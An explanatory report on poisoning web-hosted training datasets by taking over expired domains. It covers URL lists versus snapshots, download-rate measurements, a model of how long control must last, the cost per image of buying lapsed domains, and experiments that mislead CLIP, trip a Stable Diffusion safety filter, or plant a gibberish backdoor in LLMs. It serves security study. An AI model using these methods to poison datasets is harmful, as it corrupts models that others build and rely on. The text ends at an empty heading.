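# How long an attacker must control a web host to poison the datasets downloaded from it

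## How web-hosted datasets are published, fetched and poisoned

The largest datasets used to train machine-learning models come from the public web. Their makers often publish only a list of web addresses, each with a label or caption, and leave every user to fetch the content. Other makers distribute the content itself, as a stored copy of websites on a certain date. In both cases, whoever controls an address when someone fetches its content decides what enters the copy. An attacker can use that control for data poisoning, which means placing examples in a training dataset so that a model trained on it misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. How long the attacker must keep control depends mostly on who fetches the content and when.

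### Lists of addresses and stored copies

A URL-list dataset is a list of web addresses (URLs) with labels or captions, and its maintainer is whoever publishes and looks after it. A prominent example is LAION-5B, which the non-profit organisation LAION released in 2022 with 5.85 billion pairs of image address and text. According to *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), each row contains the image's address but not the image, along with an identifier, the text, the image's height and width, a score for how well image and text match, and two scores from detectors for watermarks and unsafe content.

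Size is the most obvious reason to publish a list of links instead of the images themselves. The images behind LAION-5B come to several hundred terabytes, according to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which shows how an attacker could exploit such lists. In the dataset's datasheet, in the *Appendix (LAION-5B)*, LAION rules out an archive because of its size and does not guarantee that the linked images will continue to exist. Copyright is another reason, since LAION does not own the pictures. In *Questions, answered*, LAION calls its datasets "simply indexes to the internet" and explains that it discarded the photographs after downloading them and computing the scores.

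Publishing a dataset as a list of addresses also protects privacy better than distributing stored copies. A person who finds a sensitive photograph through LAION-5B can ask the host to delete it, and if the host does, later downloads of the dataset will not include it. But an attacker can exploit the same dependence on the host, because the next owner of the address can replace the photograph in all future downloads.

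Datasets are still published as lists of web addresses. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports that DataComp's CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image addresses with texts, had passed 2 million downloads by July 2025. The release contains no images, so that figure presumably counts downloads of the list rather than of the images. Lee and colleagues could still retrieve 9.8 million of the 12.8 million images in its smallest edition. *Theia* (2026) describes similar trouble downloading Incidents1M, an image dataset released only as a file of labels and addresses because of copyright and bandwidth. To collect 100,000 intact images, the *Theia* software had to try a new address whenever a download failed permanently. It also checked that each file had arrived complete. Such a check catches a truncated file or an error page saved as an image, but it would accept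 a complete, valid image of something else.

Maintainers who are free to store the images themselves can avoid these problems. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) keeps its images on storage its maintainers control, which they can do because they understand the images to be in the public domain. The paper also points out that when a dataset is published as a list of URLs, every download uses the bandwidth of the original hosts, often public institutions.

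A snapshot dataset, by contrast, is a copy of web content that a curator collects at a certain time and publishes. Wikipedia's regular dumps of the whole encyclopedia are snapshots, as are the releases of Common Crawl, an organisation that has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes roughly once a month. Around 2022, each Common Crawl release held about 300 tebibytes from some 3 billion pages. Everyone who downloads a given release gets the copy that the curator made. Carlini and colleagues call URL lists "distributed" datasets and snapshots "centralized" ones. URL lists are often built from snapshots. LAION and the DataComp team, for example, both extracted their image addresses from Common Crawl's copies of web pages.

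The last party is the client, a person or organisation that downloads a dataset to train on it. Most clients of URL lists use an existing downloader tool, which requests each address on the list and saves what comes back next to its caption. The dominant tool is img2dataset, whose default browser signature accounted for 77% of the requests that Carlini and colleagues logged in 2022 and 2023 on listed domains they had bought. According to LAION's datasheet, img2dataset can process 100 million addresses in 20 hours on one machine, or all of LAION-5B in a week on ten.

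### One image on a timeline

Suppose a small orchard's website shows a photograph of an apple, with the alternative text "red apple on a branch" in the page's code. Common Crawl visits the page and stores the code. In the autumn of 2021, LAION's software finds the image tag in that stored copy, and one of about 300 rented machines fetches the photograph from the orchard's server. A model called CLIP then scores how well the photograph and text match. LAION discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28, and its filters removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates. This pair passes, so LAION adds the photograph's address and the text to its list and deletes the photograph.

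In 2023 the orchard closes, and an attacker gains control of the address and puts a different picture there. In 2024 a university laboratory downloads the dataset. Its downloader fetches the attacker's picture from the address and files it under "red apple on a branch".

This is split-view poisoning, in which an attacker changes the content at a listed address after the maintainer has indexed it, so that clients receive something else. The maintainer and the client look at the address at different times, and neither can see what the other saw. Nobody broke into LAION or the laboratory, and the list has not changed since its release. LAION filtered its data between September 2021 and January 2022 and began releasing the list on 31 March 2022, so even the first outside client relied on observations that were two to seven months old.

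The timing can be put in symbols. Call the time at which the maintainer indexed the address *t*, and let the attacker decide what it returns from time *a* to time *b*. The stretch from *a* to *b* is the control window. A client who fetches at time *f* receives the poisoned picture if

*t* < *a* ≤ *f* ≤ *b*.

Each client has its own fetch time, *f*. A client that fetches before the attacker gains control at *a* gets the original image and keeps it. A client that fetches after control ends at *b* gets whatever the address then serves, which may be the original, an error message or someone else's image. The attacker must therefore control the address at the time of every fetch they want to poison, and usually does not know when those fetches will happen. The obvious solution is to hold the address for a long time.

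When a dataset is distributed as a snapshot, malicious content only has to be online when the curator fetches it, not when clients download the dataset. Suppose an attacker inserts a false passage into a Wikipedia article, the curator's software copies the article ten minutes later, and an editor restores the old text ten minutes after that. The stored copy still contains the false passage, and so does every download of that edition, even years later. This attack is called frontrunning poisoning, in which an attacker changes content shortly before a snapshot is taken so that the snapshot keeps the change even if it is soon reverted.

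The attacker's difficulty here is timing. Moderators or owners remove malicious changes after some detection delay, Δ. If the curator fetches the page at time *s*, the change survives into the snapshot only when

*s* − Δ ≤ *a* ≤ *s*.

An edit is captured only if it is still live when the page is copied, at time *s*. Random vandalism will mostly miss that moment, but an attacker who can predict *s* needs the edit to stay up for only minutes. Carlini and colleagues found that Wikipedia's pages are copied in an order regular enough to make useful predictions of *s*.

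### What the attacker can and cannot change

Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker with modest skill and resources, no inside knowledge, and no help from the people who maintain or curate the dataset or write the downloader tools. The attacker can read the list of addresses, since the maintainer publishes it, and can change what some of those addresses return. The attacker cannot change the captions, which are in the maintainer's files, and cannot add addresses to the list or remove them.

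An attacker who plants material on the web before anyone collects it must guess which pages the collectors will take, but one who has the published list can look up the addresses. The filters also ran before the list was published, so they never checked the replacement picture. The match score beside the orchard's address was computed from the original picture of the apple. A client could score all the pairs again after downloading and might catch a large mismatch, but the list does not enforce this extra step.

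Earlier attacks on image-text models assumed that the attacker could write any caption. Here the captions are fixed, but the attacker can choose among them. To make a model confuse a certain picture with an apple, the attacker looks for addresses whose captions already mention apples. Snapshots of web pages don't have this limit, because the text of the page is the training example.

### How little poison can matter

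For some years researchers stated the amount of data an attacker must poison as a fraction of the dataset. The usual benchmark was 0.01%, though Carlini and colleagues cite some types of attack that worked at 0.001%. For LAION-400M, an earlier LAION list of about 408 million image-text pairs, 0.01% is roughly 41,000 images.

Their own experiment used far fewer. They picked ten target words, such as "apple", and for each one found 1,000 captions that contained the word and whose images were on domains anyone could buy. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced those 1,000 images with a single unrelated picture, then trained a CLIP model on the result. The model classified the unrelated picture as the target word for 60% of the targets. They also used captions marked unsafe to try to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion reject ten harmless pictures, and this worked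 for 90% of them. Each attack changed 0.00025% of the data. The success rates are rough because they come from one training run with ten pictures per goal, but they show that an attacker who doesn't control the captions can still do harm.

These numbers hint that the amount of poison should be measured as a number of images rather than a fraction of the dataset. The 0.01% benchmark came from work on datasets of 3 million images, where it amounts to about 300 images. In a dataset over a hundred times as large, 1,000 poisoned images were enough for most targets.

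The clearest evidence on this point concerns text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained ordinary prose, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. They wanted to create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until the trigger appears in a prompt. In this case, the model was meant to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

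The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Earlier studies of poisoning at this stage had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which for a model of that size would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

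The figure of 250 comes from the gibberish backdoor, a simple and rather harmless one. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned samples mattered more than their share of the training data in two other settings: teaching a model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and fine-tuning finished models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. They did not establish that 250 documents suffice for either. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the team did not test whether backdoors planted this early survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. It is also unknown whether the pattern holds above 13 billion parameters. The study is only indirect evidence for lists of images, and the experiment with 1,000 pictures is a closer guide.

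Even with these limits, if an attack needs only a few hundred files, one small website could hold them all. In its summary of the study, Anthropic argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting material they control into the training data at all, not the number of documents required. The length of the control window affects how hard that is.

### The persistence requirement

The persistence requirement is the control window an attacker needs to reach a stated goal. A dataset has no single persistence requirement, because "poisoning the dataset" can refer to quite different goals.

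For a URL list, the attacker's easiest goal is to poison any one client, which requires controlling the addresses until somebody next downloads the dataset. To poison ten clients, the attacker must control the addresses until the tenth download. Both periods depend on the download rate, the number of complete downloads per month. Carlini and colleagues measured this rate in 2022 and 2023, and their lower bounds were between two and a few dozen for most of the lists they studied.

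A complete download can take hours or weeks, and the downloader reaches different addresses at different times. An attacker who needs 1,000 poisoned pictures in one client's copy must control enough of the addresses when that client's downloader reaches them.

Targeting one particular organisation is harder, because the attacker has to keep control until that organisation fetches the list, which could happen tomorrow or never. The average download rate is little help in predicting when. If the organisation made its copy before the attack and always trains from that copy, the attack will fail however long the attacker keeps control.

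When a dataset is distributed as a snapshot, the attacker can achieve either of the first two goals by controlling the host for the short time when the curator fetches the data. This poisons the edition, and the number of affected clients then depends on how many people download it. The named client can avoid the poisoned data only by using a different edition or none.

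## How often datasets are downloaded, and the control time this implies

When a client downloads a dataset from a list of URLs, it fetches the files from thousands of unrelated hosts, and each host receives only the requests for its own files. Those requests are enough to recognise a download, and in August 2022 Carlini and colleagues began counting downloads this way. They bought expired domains that ten well-known lists still pointed to and logged every request for the images once hosted there.

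### Counting downloads from six domains

For each list, the team bought six domains: the three that had hosted the most images among those for sale, and three picked at random. A simple server handled requests to all of them, recording the time of each request, a hash of the visitor's IP address (the number that identifies a machine or network on the internet), the full web address and any headers. It answered every image request with a "not found" error, so downloaders skipped the image as they would have if the domain had stayed offline.

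The server received about 15 million requests a month, or roughly six every second. Some came from web crawlers and other visitors with no interest in the datasets, so the team needed a rule for what counts as a download. An IP address counted as having downloaded a list if it met two conditions within the same stretch of time:

- It fetched at least 90% of the list's addresses on the six domains, including at least one on each domain.
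- At least 50% of its requests to the team's domains were for addresses on that list.

The first condition removes visitors who took only a few images. The second removes crawlers that fetch whatever they find, on the list or not. A visitor is very unlikely to meet both by chance, since the six domains have nothing in common except the list. Carlini and colleagues found that checking three domains would have been almost as precise.

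For CC-3M, a Google list of about 3 million captioned images, the rule discards most of the IP addresses but keeps more than half of the requests. By their count, 2,401 IP addresses sent 51,000 requests in a month for CC-3M images on the six domains. The 50% condition alone would leave 2,007 addresses, and the 90% condition alone would leave 70. Together they leave 64, which sent 28,000 of the requests, or about 440 each, compared with about ten for each address the rule discards.

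The order of the requests is further evidence that the remaining visitors were downloading the dataset. The addresses in these lists are in random order, and most of the counted visitors requested them in that order, from first to last. It is hard to think of another reason to request images from unrelated websites in that sequence.

### The monthly rates

Carlini and colleagues published these rates for 2022 and 2023:

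| Dataset | Images (millions) | Released | Complete downloads a month, at least |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 2022 | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2,266 | 2022 | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1,272 | 2022 | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 2022 | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 | 2021 | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 | 2021 | 33 |
| CC-3M | 3 | 2018 | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2.6 | 2015 | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 0.11 | 2014 | 7 |
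| PubFig | 0.06 | 2010 | 15 |

The first three lists are the parts of LAION-5B with captions in English, in other languages, and in no clear language. The last three list celebrity photographs, each labelled with a name.

The rates are lower bounds, mainly because the rule assumes that each client uses a single IP address. If a client runs img2dataset on ten machines with separate IP addresses, the log shows ten visitors who each downloaded a tenth of the images, and none reaches 90%. The same can happen when a client stops halfway and resumes from another network, which the team observed. Two laboratories behind one university IP address may count as one visitor. A client who downloads several lists at the same time may also fall below 50% on each.

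People most often split the work among machines when downloading the largest lists, so the undercount is probably worst there. But according to Carlini and colleagues, these lists have low download rates mainly because people rarely download them whole, taking a subset instead. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en. Someone who downloads it requests addresses on the LAION-2B-en list, but far fewer than 90% of them, and the log contains visitors who fit this pattern.

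Lee and colleagues did the same with CommonPool in 2025. They lacked the storage for the full list, so they took only its two smallest editions, the larger of which is 1% of the whole. Under the 90% rule, this would not count as a download of CommonPool, but they would still have received any poisoned images in that 1%. The table therefore understates, perhaps by a lot, how many clients an attacker could reach with at least a few images.

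The paper's download figures are not fully consistent. It gives 3 downloads a month as the minimum for any list, but its table shows 2 for LAION-1B-nolang. The 64 IP addresses a month for CC-3M are also hard to reconcile with a rate of 29. The server ran for six months according to the original version and twelve according to the revised one, although both base their total of "over 800 downloads" on six months. The ten rates add up to 115 a month, or 690 downloads in six months and 1,380 in twelve, so six months fits better, though neither is exact. These discrepancies matter little for an order-of-magnitude estimate, but the figures are not precise enough to clearly distinguish a rate of 2 from a rate of 3.

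### How long one download takes

Carlini and colleagues saw some clients finish downloading Conceptual 12M, a list of 12 million images, in a few hours, while others took several weeks. Some clients split the list into chunks and downloaded them in parallel, and others paused and resumed a few hours later.

According to the img2dataset documentation, a well-configured machine can download CC-3M in one hour, Conceptual 12M in five hours and LAION-400M in 3.5 days. The tool splits a list into shards of 10,000 addresses by default, and several processes each work through one shard at a time, with many requests running at once. After an interruption, the client can rerun the tool to fetch only the missing shards.

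The tool normally visits each address once and keeps what it gets. By default, it does not retry a failed image within a shard, although it can retry a whole shard that failed. An attacker therefore usually has one chance per address per client, which may come at any time between the first hour and the third week.

### Newer signs of activity, and why hub counters don't help

Nobody seems to have repeated the logging experiment since 2023. There are plenty of newer download numbers, but most of them measure something else.

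The largest download counts come from Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face's counter showed 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool, with half a million in October 2024. That monthly figure is tens of thousands of times the rates Carlini and colleagues measured for the big LAION lists. It is not plausible that each of those half a million downloads fetched the images in even the smallest CommonPool edition, because the hosts would then have received about 6.4 trillion image requests that month, or 2.4 million every second.

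The counter registers requests for files on Hugging Face's own servers. The DataComp repository contains only metadata, and Hugging Face cannot see the traffic when clients later fetch the images from the original hosts. Conceptual 12M is an even clearer case, because its repository, Google Research's *conceptual_12m*, takes up only 12.5 kilobytes, less than a small photograph. According to its description on Hugging Face, the dataset provides the image addresses and leaves the user to fetch the images.

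The counter can also overstate downloads. Hugging Face counts all files that one IP address requests within five minutes as one download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*, so someone who spends an hour collecting the many files of a large list could be counted up to twelve times. A HEAD request, which asks for information about a file without transferring it, also counts as a download. Before September 2024, Hugging Face instead counted calls to its Python loading function. The October jump in downloads that Hong and colleagues report came right after this change, so the new method may explain part of it.

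The public download counts are also too coarse to show when interest in a dataset rises and falls. According to a reply to hongrach in the Hugging Face forum thread *How to track dataset downloads over time?*, the public interface gives only totals for the last 30 days and for all time. Paying organisations can export daily counts for their own datasets, but these include repeat downloads by the same user.

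Website operators have better evidence, though it is anecdotal. In April 2023, VICE's *An AI Scraping Tool Is Overwhelming Websites With Traffic* reported the experience of Terence Eden, who runs OpenBenches, a collection of photographs of memorial benches. His hosting company alerted him to what looked like a sustained attack but turned out to be img2dataset. In February 2025, a website operator replying to Tobu's comment on the Linux news site LWN searched his logs for img2dataset's default browser signature. He found it only on requests for images, never pages, which is how a list download looks from the host's side. This suggests that clients were still fetching images from the original hosts, but he gave no dates or counts, so the download rate can't be estimated from his reply.

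The rates from 2022 and 2023 are thus still the best available. They may be out of date in either direction.

### From a download rate to a control window

The model below converts Carlini and colleagues' download rates into a required control time. They did not make this conversion themselves, and the model is a simple calculation original to this report.

Let *λ* be the download rate and *T* the length of the control window. Assume for now that downloads begin at random, independently of each other and at a constant average rate, and that each takes no time. The attacker then catches *λT* downloads on average. To find the chance of catching at least one, divide the window into *n* tiny slices. A download begins in any given slice with probability *λT*/*n*, so the chance that none begins in any slice is (1 − *λT*/*n*)ⁿ. As the slices get smaller, this approaches e^(−*λT*), and therefore

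P(at least one download) = 1 − e^(−*λT*).

For a 95% chance of at least one download, e^(−*λT*) must fall to 0.05, so *λT* must be about 3. The attacker therefore needs a window of about 3/*λ*. This is nine days at 10 downloads a month, the rate for LAION-400M, and 45 days at 2 a month, the lowest rate in the table.

If the goal is to poison ten clients instead of one, *λT* has to be about 15.7 for the same 95% chance. That takes 47 days at the higher rate and nearly eight months at the lower one.

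The calculation is different when the attacker targets one particular client. Suppose that client will download the list exactly once, at a time equally likely to fall anywhere in a period of length *H*. If the attacker controls the host for a window of length *T* within that period, the chance that the window includes the download is *T*/*H*. This chance doesn't depend on how often other clients download the list, so a popular list is no easier to use against a particular organisation than an obscure one.

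The next table assumes 30-day months and, for the named client, a period *H* of one year. The 15-day and 65-day windows represent the shorter control an attacker might get over a cloud resource, and the one-year window represents an ordinary domain registration.

| Control window | Average caught at 10 a month | Chance of at least one | Average caught at 2 a month | Chance of at least one | Chance of catching the named client |
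|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | 0.014 | 1.4% | 0.003 | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 15 days | 5 | 99.3% | 1 | 63% | 4% |
| 65 days | 22 | over 99.9% | 4.3 | 98.7% | 18% |
| 1 year | 120 | over 99.9% | 24 | over 99.9% | 100% |

Two weeks of control are thus enough to catch someone who downloads a moderately popular list, and a full year mostly adds more victims. The chance of catching the named client, however, grows only in proportion to the time and takes 347 days to reach 95%.

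Since the measured rates are lower bounds, these windows are upper bounds, as long as the other assumptions hold. If the true rate for LAION-400M was 20 downloads a month, an attacker would have needed four and a half days instead of nine. Nine days is therefore not a safe limit on how long a hijacked host can go unnoticed.

### When the window is shorter than the download

Downloads take time, so an attacker who controls the host for only part of a download poisons only part of the copy. Suppose a download lasts *d* and proceeds at a steady pace. Because the list is in random order, the attacker's addresses are scattered throughout it. If the window of control overlaps with half of the download, the client will receive about half of the attacker's images. Fetching chunks in parallel changes which of these images the client receives, but not roughly how many.

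At 10 downloads of LAION-400M a month, each taking 3.5 days, slightly more than one is in progress at any time on average. An attacker who controls addresses in the dataset for an hour therefore has about a 69% chance of overlapping with at least one download, compared with the 1.4% in the table. But an hour is only 1/84 of 3.5 days, so an attacker who controls 1,000 addresses would place about 12 images in a client's copy, far short of the 1,000 that Carlini and colleagues used for each target in their training experiment. To place 1,000 in an hour, the attacker would need to control about 84,000 addresses, or 0.02% of the list.

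More generally, suppose the attack needs *n* images in one client's copy and the attacker controls *M* addresses. The window must overlap with at least a share *f* = *n*/*M* of the download, so it must last at least *fd*. Above that minimum, the average number of clients who receive enough poison is

*λ*(*T* + *d* − 2*fd*).

The formula gives the length of the range of starting times for which enough of the download falls within the window. A download may begin up to (1 − *f*)*d* before the window opens, because at least a fraction *f* of it will still remain, but it must begin at least *fd* before the window closes.

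If the attack needs every address the attacker controls, then *f* is 1 and the average falls to *λ*(*T* − *d*). This reduction has little effect for a fast download from a popular list. For LAION-400M and a 15-day window, the chance of poisoning at least one client completely is about 98%, compared with 99.3% when download duration is ignored. The effect is much larger for LAION-1B-nolang. At img2dataset's usual speed of 100 million images in 20 hours, one machine needs 10.6 days to download that list. A 15-day window leaves 4.4 days in which a download can start and still finish in time, so at 2 downloads a month the chance drops from 63% to 25%.

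An attacker can make up for this by controlling more addresses. With twice as many as the attack needs, *f* is 1/2 and the terms in *d* cancel, which brings the chance back to 63%. Extra addresses can therefore partly replace time, and an attacker with a large enough surplus needs a window of only a fraction of a download.

The steady pace is a simplification. If a client pauses for the night and the attacker controls the host only during that pause, the client downloads no poisoned data, even though the attacker had control during the download period.

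### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption that downloads begin independently is probably the weakest. A new paper or tutorial could send several people to the same list in one week. Suppose that ten downloads a month come in bursts of five, so that bursts begin at an average rate of two a month. Over a given period, the attacker still catches the same number of downloads on average, but needs 45 days of control instead of nine for a 95% chance of catching at least one. For a given average rate, clustering always makes a short window more likely to catch no downloads, and more damaging if it catches any.

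It's unclear how strongly downloads cluster. In a survey of online cultural collections, the Engelberg Center at New York University found that bots tend to come in brief swarms, which may be becoming more frequent. But the survey covers bots of every kind, and on a small website a single client can look like a swarm. Carlini and colleagues do not report whether the starting times in their log were clustered.

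Downloads probably also surge just after a list is released. The log would have missed any such surge for LAION-5B, which had been public for about five months when logging began. COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, near the start of logging, and its rate of 5 downloads a month gives no sign of a large surge, although an average over several months could hide one. If there is a surge, an attacker who already controls some addresses on release day would need to control them for less time than the model predicts. An attacker could have control that early because collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, and some of its domains had expired before the list was released.

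The rate may also fall as a list ages. Carlini and colleagues conclude that people request newer datasets more often than older ones, but their table supports this only loosely. PubFig, the oldest of the ten, had more complete downloads than any LAION list, perhaps because it is so small. Still, if the rate for LAION-400M has dropped from 10 a month to 1 since 2022, an attacker now needs three months of control for a 95% chance of catching at least one client. Maintainers can also change the rate abruptly. Hong and colleagues recount that LAION took LAION-5B down in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. An attacker who gained control between those dates could reach only people who still had the old list or used one derived from it.

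Stored copies cause a different problem, because people can use them without fetching images from the original hosts. Hugging Face also hosts Pixel Parsing's *cc12m-wds*, a copy of Conceptual 12M with the images included. Anyone who uses that copy does not appear in a log like the one Carlini and colleagues kept. A company can also download the images on a list once, keep them privately, and train on them for years. An attacker who wants to poison any client therefore has fewer downloads to catch, but each may be used to train many models.

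Infrequent downloading mostly lowers the odds for an attacker targeting a particular company. The formula *T*/*H* assumes that the client will download the list during the period. If a company already has a copy, there may be only a 30% chance that it will download the list again in the coming year. In that case, 65 days of control would have about a 5% chance of catching a download, and controlling the addresses for the whole year would raise this only to 30%.

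## Control through expired domains

An attacker who registers a domain controls it for at least a year. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain name system, lets registrars sell domains in one-year increments, up to a total of ten years. If the holder doesn't renew a domain, it eventually goes back on sale, but existing links still point to it.

Links to an expired domain continue to bring it traffic. For *Domains do change their spots* (2022), researchers monitored expired domains after re-registration. Notable examples were the former addresses of a usage-statistics service for university computer labs, an internet radio station and control servers for malware. A dataset distributed as a list of URLs also brings traffic to expired domains, because downloaders request the listed URLs regardless of who now holds the domains.

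### From expiry to a new holder

For generic domains, such as those ending in .com or .org, ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* requires the registrar to send the holder reminders about a month before the registration expires, about a week before, and within five days after. If the holder still does not renew, the name goes through the stages below, whose lengths come from ICANN's *Domain Name Renewal Complaint* (2017).

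| Stage | Length | Who can take the name | What a listed address returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal grace period | 0 to 45 days, depending on the registrar | The old holder, by renewing | Often the old content at first, then an error or an expiry notice |
| Redemption | 30 days | The old holder, for a fee | An error |
| Pending deletion | 5 days | Nobody | An error |
| Release | Until someone registers the name | Anyone | An error |

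Suppose the orchard's registration expires on 1 March. If the registrar deletes it the same day, the name becomes free around 5 April. If the registrar waits the full 45 days, the name becomes free around 20 May. Either way, the domain stops working for at least 35 days before a stranger can register it. A maintainer who looked up every listed domain once a month would find each lapsed name before a new holder could serve anything from it, and could take its addresses off the list. Clients with an old copy of the list would still be exposed.

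Some domains change hands without this gap. *Game of Registrars* (2017) describes registrars that sell their customers' expired names before deletion, so the names skip redemption. Country-code domains, such as those ending in .uk or .de, follow national rules. Infoblox, a network-security company, reports in *Drop Something?* (2026) that some of these domains have shorter recovery periods or none.

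Released names go to whoever registers them first, according to ICANN's *FAQs for Registrants* (2018). Specialised services compete for the attractive ones, but *Game of Registrars* found that buyers re-registered only 10% of deleted .com domains on the day of deletion. A domain that is worthless to these services can still have hosted thousands of the images listed in a dataset.

### Why a year makes timing unnecessary

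With a year of control, an attacker hardly needs to predict when clients will fetch the images. At the measured download rates, 45 days of control gave a 95% chance of covering a complete download, even for the least downloaded list. A year is much longer than the slowest downloads take, so most clients that start during the year will request all of the attacker's images before control ends.

A one-year registration may be too short only if the attacker wants to reach one particular organisation. The attacker can then renew, although this may cost more than the first year because, according to ICANN, registrars often discount the initial term.

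### How much of each dataset is on expired domains

Carlini and colleagues measured how many listed images an outsider could take over this way. They looked up every domain on each list from two data centres, once in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups reported that the name did not exist. The three-month gap excludes short outages. It also means that many of the names they counted had probably been through the whole recovery process without anyone new registering them.

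An expired domain may not be for sale, since its old holder may still have the right to redeem it. The team called a domain buyable only if at least one registrar offered it in August 2022. They left out names that squatters had registered for resale, because buying those is often slow and expensive. They then ranked the buyable domains by listed images per dollar and worked down the ranking until they had spent a hypothetical $1,000. Since they checked prices for only the top 10,000 domains per list, the buyable shares are lower bounds.

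The last column below multiplies the buyable share by the size of the dataset.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Buyable for $1,000, at least | Approximate number of buyable images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 450,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 250,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
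| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600–700 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |

The paper's text gives a slightly different range for the buyable share, 0.02% to 0.79%. The table is dated 2023 and the text refers to August 2022, so they probably use prices from different years.

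At the prices Google's registrar charged in July 2023, less than $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of each list. For LAION-400M that is about 41,000 images, or nearly 700 per dollar. Returns fall quickly after that, because an attacker would first buy the domains with the most images per dollar. Spending $1,000 instead of $60 costs about 17 times as much but buys control of only about five times as much of LAION-400M.

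Older lists tend to have a larger share of their images on expired domains because the domains have had more time to lapse. For each of the three lists of celebrity faces, the expired share divided by the list's age in 2022 is between 0.5% and 0.6% a year. But COYO-700M was new in 2022 and had a larger expired share than CC-3M, which was four years older, so age is not the only factor. Perhaps some lists draw on less stable websites than others.

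The number of images on expired domains matters more to an attacker than their share of the dataset, and by that measure the newer lists are far more exposed. For $1,000, an attacker can buy control of only about 190 images in PubFig, which has the highest expired share in the table, but 230,000 in LAION-2B-en, which has the lowest.

These figures also leave out domains that had lapsed but that someone else had already registered. Such a domain has a DNS record again, so a lookup gives the same result as for a domain that never lapsed. The share of images whose domain has changed owners since the maintainer indexed them must therefore be higher than the table suggests, though nobody has measured by how much.

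COYO-700M was released while the team was writing the paper, so they could check it on its first day. Expired domains covering 0.1% of its images were already on sale for less than $1,000 in total, because some domains had lapsed during the long collection. Even a client who downloads a list on release day can therefore encounter expired domains. These return errors until someone buys them, but an attacker can start buying as soon as the list is public.

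Three datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had the same weakness. The share of data on expired domains was 0.14% for MMC4-FF, 0.24% for Falcon RefinedWeb and 0.09% for OBELISC, and $1,000 would have bought enough of those domains to control at least 0.01% of each dataset. There appears to be no later count for any of the thirteen datasets. Lee and colleagues encountered failed downloads in CommonPool in 2025, but those failures don't show how much of the data was on expired domains, because a deleted file on a live domain fails in much the same way as a file on an expired one.

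These figures are all for an outsider who has to buy access. Someone who already owns a listed website can replace its images at no extra cost for as long as they keep the site. Their share of the list is whatever their own site hosts, which the price figures do not cover.

### What the replaced images did to a model

A domain's new owner can replace the images it hosts but not their captions. In an experiment on LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues found that replacing 1,000 images per target was still enough to change a model's behavior. The domains hosting the images for all ten misclassification targets would have cost at most $1,000 in total.

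CLIP, the type of model the researchers trained, turns each image and each text into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Training moves each image towards its caption. To classify an image, the model compares the image's position with those of 1,000 possible labels and chooses the closest. If an image unrelated to apples appears with 1,000 different captions that all mention apples, training moves the image towards the word "apple", which the captions share.

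The attack on the safety filter is similar. The filter supplied with Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a fixed list of sexual or otherwise unsafe concepts, and rejects any image positioned too close to one of them. If a harmless picture appears in the training data with 1,000 captions that LAION's metadata marked as unsafe, training moves the picture towards those concepts.

Training a CLIP model is expensive, so the team tested all twenty attacks in a single model, trained on 16 processors with 32 passes through the data. With only ten pictures per goal, the success rates have wide margins of error. A standard 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 83% for the 60% success rate in misclassification, and 60% to 98% for the 90% success rate against the safety filter.

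The attack on each target replaced 0.00025% of the images in the dataset. The paper's appendix misprints this share as 0.000025%, which would be only 100 images. All twenty attacks together changed about 20,000 images, or 0.005% of the dataset, which is half of the 0.01% that an attacker could have bought for $60 a year.

Far fewer than 1,000 images might have worked, but the team did not test smaller numbers. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) reports that the success of its single-target attack levelled off at 35 poisoned samples per target image. In that attack, however, the attacker writes the captions, which someone who buys a domain cannot do. An attacker limited to existing captions probably needs more samples, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

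The experiment also made some things easy for the attacker. All the replacement images for a given target were identical, so a client who removed duplicates before training would have kept one copy instead of 1,000. An attacker could vary the picture, but the experiment does not show how well that would work. The safety-filter result applies only to a filter built on the poisoned model. Existing copies of Stable Diffusion used a model trained earlier, so replacing images on the web afterwards could not affect them.

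### What can end control early

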